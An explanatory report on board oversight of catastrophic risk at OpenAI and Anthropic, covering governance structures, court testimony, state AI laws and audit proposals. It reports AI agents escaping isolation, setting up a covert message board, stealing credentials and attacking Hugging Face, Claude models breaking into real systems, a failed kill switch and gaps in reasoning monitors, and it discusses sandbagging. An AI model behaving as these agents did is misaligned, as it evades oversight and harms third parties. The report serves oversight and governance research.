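The score also can't test directors' beliefs about the catastrophe itself. A director who puts the yearly risk of a meltdown at 0% and one who puts it at 1% will have almost identical scores until one happens. After the discovery, the NRC told FirstEnergy that unacceptable events always have a low probability, and that the company's attitude to cracked nozzles had been that they "can't happen", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

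## What is known of how the OpenAI and Anthropic boards oversee catastrophic risk

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, had serious near misses in 2026, when models they were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Such incidents are warnings that an assessor can trace, like the acid deposits at Davis-Besse. But most of what the public knows about the two boards comes from descriptions of their formal powers and from the companies' statements. Testimony and independent investigations, which are better evidence of what directors did, are scarce.

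### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a company controlled by the board of a nonprofit. On 17 November that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

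Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last claim matters most for oversight, because directors who believe a safeguard is working have little reason to check it. But Toner had lost her seat in the dispute with Altman. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT as a research preview, so managers may not have thought the board needed advance notice.

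More evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist in 2023 and another of the four directors, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. Much of the material came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of it himself. The board therefore had a warning from inside the company, which Pike River's directors never managed to get, but it acted before testing that warning thoroughly.

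The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out once the staff and investors sided with him. An assessor who read only the company's legal documents would have thought this board unusually powerful.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, oversaw the work. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far more than a consultant reads for an ordinary board review.

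In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. The old board had acted within its discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same day.

The summary does not settle whether Toner's claims are true. A chief executive could leave a board badly informed without his conduct requiring dismissal, and the directors could have distrusted what he told them about safety without thinking any product was dangerous. WilmerHale may have examined her examples in detail, but readers of the summary cannot tell what it found. The review was also about a past dismissal, so even the full findings might include little about what the current directors learn from management.

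### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee of four members, including Altman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out that his role might attract scrutiny, since the committee would be examining the company he ran. That September the company made the committee independent, under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and promised both regular reports on later models.

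Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and senior managers approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions", which could mean questioning the advisory group before every release or reading a summary afterwards.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviewed each one in September. The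 table shows those most relevant to oversight.

| What OpenAI agreed | What outsiders knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits | The company's charter contains this rule |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | OpenAI had not published the contract |
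| The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model | Kolter had testified about delays |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings | Kolter held the post, but his attendance was not public |
| Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the Foundation's board | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The agreement was private, and no staff were known to work on oversight |

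The Not For Private Gain campaign judged OpenAI compliant on only five of the 20 concessions. It presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. Outsiders can check little, since even campaigners with strong reason to look for breaches had to presume compliance on so many concessions.

They called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule about considering only the mission, citing the year's security incidents. This inference is weak, because an accident could still happen under directors who cared only about safety. Showing a breach would require evidence of the reasons directors gave for a decision.

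The campaigners' concern about independence is easier to check. In September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a business that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards to some extent supervise themselves, but they also hear what the company's board hears. A fully separate Foundation board might know much less.

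The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed a second director who is not on the company's board, Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research group on the subject. He has joined the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also advises the government centre that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. Kolter and Christiano give the committee the knowledge of the hazard that BP's and Pike River's boards lacked. It is less clear whether they have the time, since directors are part-time.

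### What Kolter and Taylor said in court

The best public evidence of what the committee has done comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

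Kolter's testimony is more informative than a statement that the committee exists, because he was under oath and described specific acts that records could contradict. Those acts also resemble the requests for information that were revealing in the Israeli minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of committees that oversee well would have delayed at least two models by the time Kolter testified, but only 40% of weak ones would have. The testimony would have a likelihood ratio of 2, and a reader who gave the committee a 50% chance of overseeing well should raise that to 67%.

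The ratio would be lower if managers had already expected to miss those release dates, since even a weak committee could then have requested the delays without resistance. In the testimony the campaigners quote, Kolter does not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concern. His testimony is also about releases, while the worst incident of 2026 happened inside the company, during testing.

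Taylor, who also testified, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. He described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. But the question was about research staff, so his answer reveals little about how the committee works.

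### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot". The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which compiled them from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers and news reports.

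- **May:** A team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashed an internal server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board.
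- **7 July:** The company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents found another way to communicate, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not realised for about a week that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The public evidence does not reach board level. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee played any part before the attack. If the committee heard about the message board in May and asked for a fix, its oversight was working even though the fix failed. If it first learned of the problem from Hugging Face's announcement, escalation had failed, as it did at Pike River. The committee's papers from May to July would show which account is closer to the truth.

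They might also show whether directors knew how much of the company's work went unmonitored. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. A director who heard in the spring that OpenAI monitored its riskiest work could have asked which work it did not monitor.

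OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published an investigation in August, but it examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Outsiders therefore have some independent evidence about the models but almost none about the directors. BP's own investigation of Texas City also did not extend to the board.

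### Who decided to pause training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until the company had more evidence that the model was aligned. The announcement does not mention the board or the committee, or specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. According to Not For Private Gain, the run restarted ten days later. The committee may have approved the restart, but if OpenAI had published a criterion in advance, outsiders could at least have checked the decision against it.

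OpenAI was already late in following one of its own rules. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, because OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities, but by September it had still not updated the framework. It had slowed training and promised a revision, but a committee that oversees decisions under the framework should have noticed the missing safeguards much earlier.

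The August announcement included one rule precise enough to test. Staff were expected to pause the work if monitoring software raised an alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. On 20 September an agent exploited a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the job until 2.5 hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

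OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The directors' job is to find out afterwards why 2.5 hours passed when the limit was half an hour, and whether the company has tested the replacement, which is meant to halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Because they are part-time, they would not be expected to answer an alert on a Sunday themselves.

During that pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns and that the head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The researchers seem to have successfully escalated their concerns, at least to the managers who decide on releases. The committee could have requested the delay, as Kolter said it had done with other models, but the Associated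 Press report does not mention such a request.

In November OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, from research to public release, and the committee oversees them. If staff disagree about whether to disclose an incident, the advisory group decides. This account describes a standing arrangement, much as a proxy statement does, and doesn't show whether the committee insisted on the September pause or only learned of it afterwards.

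### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with one board and no nonprofit above it. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of the directors. Anthropic describes the Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint and remove a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, present the Trust as an innovative way to govern an AI company. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their article is a good guide to the design but not an independent assessment of it.

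The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, for instance by putting Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board, as Anthropic announced. Anthropic's president stressed his experience of a heavily regulated industry. According to Anthropic, the trustees also advise the board and management on reducing the risks of AI, but it is harder to find out how often they do so and whether anyone takes the advice.

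Choosing directors is a slow way for Anthropic's trustees to influence safety. OpenAI's committee can halt the release of a model, whereas trustees who disliked a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Anthropic also disclosed at the start that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Critics have argued that the Trust might therefore be unable to do anything that shareholders strongly oppose. Nobody can know whether they are right until the trustees and shareholders disagree. A board's formal powers can differ from its power in practice, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

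Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, gives the board a more direct role. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. The board therefore approved the rules but was only told of the decisions made under them, so its oversight of those decisions depended on what it did with the reports.

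Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the 2026 AI Safety Index listed the company among those that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. If the approval rule still applied at the time, the directors voted for the change. An assessor with access to the minutes could check what reasons they gave, what the trustees advised and whether anyone disagreed.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

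On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open in an outside partner's test environment. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

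In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September it published a much longer assessment of the models' behaviour, which added a fourth incident. Anthropic now concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the targets were real, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

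This correction would make a good test of the board. If managers briefed the directors in July, they probably gave the milder explanation. An assessor could ask each director what caused the incidents and see whether the answer matches the July explanation or the September one.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while preparing transcripts for METR. No manager could have escalated it before then, so even a board with perfect reporting would not have heard about it. The directors could only have helped by asking beforehand how the company would know if a model reached the internet during a test. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

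The introduction and summary of the assessment do not mention the board or the Trust. This is weak evidence about either, because the assessment is a technical study of how models behaved. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, attributes the decision to the company without identifying who made it.

METR may learn more, because Anthropic agreed to let it investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR could ask them when they told the directors and what the directors did next. But the agreement is to investigate the incidents, so METR might reasonably consider the board outside its scope.

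### Documents that would help

None of the documents described here is an evaluation of either board. Judging by the Post Office's reviews, a typical board evaluation might not add much unless the reviewer had traced a real incident.

OpenAI would have to disclose more if it listed on a stock market. Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. A US listing would subject it to the disclosure rule on risk oversight and, if it chose the New York Stock Exchange, to the annual self-evaluation requirement. Investors would then know more about the committee's structure, but they might not learn what it had been told about the agents' message board.

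Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include more useful information in the annual report on its mission that the attorneys general required, including the document that defines the committee's authority, the times the committee delayed a model, and how it learned of each security incident. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing how its models work. The attorneys general can also ask OpenAI directly, since the agreements provide for regular meetings with its leaders and let the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They could start by asking when Kolter first heard that the agents were talking to one another.

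## What laws and audits could reveal about an AI company's board

Some disclosure rules apply to AI companies even if they are not listed on a stock market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk that apply to the largest AI developers, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. All four concern how companies manage dangerous models and cover directors only briefly.

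### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law's text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how the company reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively in-house.

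Neither provision mentions the board. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a developer could comply by writing that management keeps the board informed.

The developer must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework says a board committee reviews every release, skipping a review breaks the law. The possible penalty gives the company some reason to keep specific promises, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording in the framework.

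SB 53 gives directors a role in only one place. The company must give employees who work on the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report dangers, and it must share their disclosures and its responses with "officers and directors" at least once a quarter. (It need not share a disclosure with a director accused in it.) This is close to a legal duty to escalate concerns to the board. With a similar channel, the ferry company's engineer could have brought the fire pumps to the board's attention.

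But a disclosure made just after one quarterly report could take almost three months to reach the directors, and the law does not specify what they should do with it. Outsiders will not see the disclosure. From 2027 the attorney general will publish information about the employee reports that reach the state, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it will reveal nothing about a particular board.

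New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version would have required developers to designate senior compliance staff, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then amended it, and developers will instead publish a framework much like California's, which also has to cover internal governance. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so it does not require quarterly reports to directors. A company's New York framework will probably reveal nothing about its board that its California framework doesn't.

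### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires developers to hire an independent auditor, which neither of the other two states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

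The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on governance. It adds that the yearly audit must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". To assess empowerment, an auditor could ask whether the head of safety has ever stopped a release, and whether that person can go to the board without the chief executive's permission.

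How closely the auditor examines directors will depend on what the company has promised in its framework. The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks, which requires a developer to comply with the framework it has written. If that framework gives a board committee the final say on releases, the committee's minutes are evidence of compliance, and the Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. If the framework never mentions the board, the company can plausibly refuse to provide board minutes.

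Illinois also copied California's rule on sharing employees' disclosures with directors, but put it in a section that the required audit doesn't cover. Davis Wright Tremaine says directors will receive "disclosure summaries", but the Act refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. A summary could leave out whatever made a disclosure alarming, and no auditor has to check which version the directors get.

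Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The company must keep its own copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the report would probably be available to an inquiry after a disaster.

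### The European code

The EU's legal obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

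Under the chapter, developers divide responsibility for severe risks among five levels. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the first is "the management body in its supervisory function or another independent body". The second is the management body in its executive function, meaning the people who run the company.

The EU code comes closer than the state laws to assigning boards the oversight of catastrophic risk. But the words "or another independent body" let a company give the job to, for example, an advisory council instead. An outsider who learned how a company had divided these responsibilities would know whom to question, but not what those people had done. The committee matrix in an American proxy statement has the same limitation.

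### Assessors with inside access

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included embedded evaluators among the principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had already granted outside evaluators permanent access in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

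*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same is true of almost every document a company publishes about itself.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this principle under the heading "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Such access would be excellent for seeing how a warning starts, because the evaluator could read test results, follow staff discussions and notice who seems worried. But most employees never see board papers, so unless the access extends to the company secretary's files, the evaluator could follow a warning up to the senior managers and then lose track of it. Evaluators on site can also miss a problem entirely, as the nuclear regulator's inspectors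 did with the leak at Davis-Besse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover governance as well as models and computing hardware. It found that existing outside assessments mostly test what models can do and include comparatively little about how companies govern risk. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could benefit if companies had to buy audits.

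A January 2026 paper defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which takes from a few weeks to a few months, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and cannot detect a gap between its documents and its practice, so the audit would be of little use for judging a board. At the next level, which takes months, auditors read release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions, then interview staff about how the company really makes decisions. The two highest levels involve continuous access and aim to catch deliberate deception, but they were not yet feasible when the paper came out.

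Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted audit report to the company's board. Directors need it to do their job, but an auditor who reports to the board may hesitate to criticise the directors. If the audit covers the directors' own conduct, someone else, such as a regulator, should receive it too.

DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the organisations that carry out such audits. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

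### Objections to audits

Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since some details of their models would help rivals or criminals. Illinois allows a company to make auditors read documents on its premises and to forbid notes and copies. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not allow redactions merely to avoid embarrassment, and whether a committee saw a test result before it voted would hardly count as a trade secret. The weakness in these rules is that the company makes the redactions itself.

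Capture is harder to prevent, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Anthropic's draft federal bill treats payment similarly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which recounts Politico's reporting. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still want to be rehired the next year, as may the firms that review British boards. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the main rival bill and thinks Anthropic's commercial interests shaped it, so companies may influence the rules as well as the auditors.

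Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an official body to audit the auditors. Someone other than the developer might have to pay for audits at the two highest levels of assurance, and they make this a condition of the third level. Evaluators who work inside a company for years risk coming to see it as its staff do. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn where to look.

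Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, while continuous access would cost several million dollars a year. Illinois's audit rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost them at most about 0.2% of their revenue.

The shortage of auditors is probably the most serious practical problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited, and would let a lead auditor hire specialists for work it cannot do itself. The board's part of the audit may be the easiest to staff. Former bank examiners and accident investigators know how to read minutes and question directors, and could work alongside someone who understands model tests. The Baker Panel combined different kinds of expertise in this way at BP.

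### A dangerous finding nine days before release

Suppose a hypothetical AI developer uses a 20-stage test to check whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Under its framework, the company cannot sell a model that completes more than 10 stages until a board committee has seen how well the model's safeguards work.

Nine days before a planned release, a tester finds that the new model completes 14 stages. With the safeguards on, testers still get dangerous answers in 6 of 50 attempts. The finding then travels up the company:

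- **Tester's note:** "14 of 20 stages; the limit is 10. Safeguards failed in 6 of 50 attempts."
- **Team leader's summary:** "Over the limit. Safeguards blocked 88% of attempts."
- **Safety chief's memo:** "One biology result over the limit, now mitigated."
- **Committee paper:** "All tests complete. Remaining risk after safeguards: low."

Nobody has told an outright lie, but the committee approves the release without learning that the model went over the limit or how often the safeguards failed.

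The table sets out the records an assessor would need. It assumes that evaluators have employee-like access and that the Illinois audits have begun.

| Record | Who holds it | Who could obtain it | What would count against the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Testing team | An embedded evaluator or an Illinois auditor | Nothing by itself, but it shows what directors needed to hear |
| The summaries | Safety managers | An embedded evaluator or an Illinois auditor | Directors had no source of information except the last summary |
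| The committee paper | Company secretary | An Illinois auditor, because the framework gives the committee a role | It left out the safeguard results and directors accepted it |
| The minutes | Company secretary | An Illinois auditor or, at a Delaware company, a shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing | Nobody asked whether any test went over its limit |
| The decision | Chief executive and committee | An Illinois auditor | The release came before the approval, or the company raised the limit that week without recording why |
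| The follow-up | Safety team | An embedded evaluator or the next year's auditor | Directors never asked whether the safeguards had improved |

An outsider without special access would have one useful document, the report that SB 53 requires the company to publish by the time it releases the model. It must summarize the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the report showed that the model had exceeded a limit, the public would have learned more than the committee did. An assessor who later obtained the committee paper could compare it with the report.

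This board's clearest failure was approving the release without seeing the safeguard results that the company's own rule required. It would be a failure even if nobody ever misused the model. The directors knew the rule and could have asked for the missing figures.

The verdict would be different if the paper had included the 6 failures in 50. Suppose the directors had then asked how the testers got past the safeguards, learned that monitoring would catch most such attempts, recorded their reasons and approved the release. An assessor might still think the decision reckless, but the board would have known what it was deciding.

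One finding is a small sample, so the assessor should trace several. Under the invented rates used for Davis-Besse, warnings reach a good board intact 80% of the time and a weak board 40% of the time. If the chance that the board is good starts at 50%, three intact warnings would raise it to 89%, while one diluted warning would lower it from 50% to 25%. In practice, 89% is too high, because the three warnings would probably pass through the same managers and so would not be independent.

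### Difficulties particular to AI developers

An AI developer can finish testing and release a model between two board meetings. If a board meets every 60 days, a nine-day period has a 15% chance of including a scheduled meeting. A committee that can meet at short notice is therefore more important at an AI developer than at most companies, and an assessor should check how quickly it has actually met. Directors can also approve the conditions for a release in advance, which leaves them less to decide in a hurry.

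Rapid development is a bigger problem for audits of models than for audits of boards. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They count governance and safety culture among the parts of a company that change more slowly, which suit periodic assessment. An auditor who arrives ten months after a release may be too late to affect that model, but can still find out how the committee handled the release.

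A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others. For models in internal use, the company sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. If the model in the example had stayed in-house, the public would have had no report to compare with the committee paper.

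Experts often disagree about what a test result means. A fire pump either delivers enough water or it doesn't, but a model that completes 14 stages of a written test may or may not be able to help a real attacker. An assessor only needs to find out whether specialists inside the company disagreed and whether the directors heard both views, not who was right. If a board paper gives the risk as "low" when two of the five testers thought it was high, the directors are missing information they needed.

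There are also far fewer leading AI developers to compare than nuclear plants. If managers at one developer tone down a third of serious warnings before they reach the board, nobody can yet say whether that is unusually bad. An auditor with several clients could trace a dozen warnings at each, and the Illinois authorities could compare the published reports if the companies do not redact the relevant pages.

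Finally, a model may behave differently during testing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. If the model in the example had completed only 8 stages because it was sandbagging, the tester's note, the summaries and the committee paper could all have accurately reported a misleading result. The assessor could not fairly blame the directors for believing it, but could check whether they had ever asked how the company would detect sandbagging, and whether they had received a proper answer.
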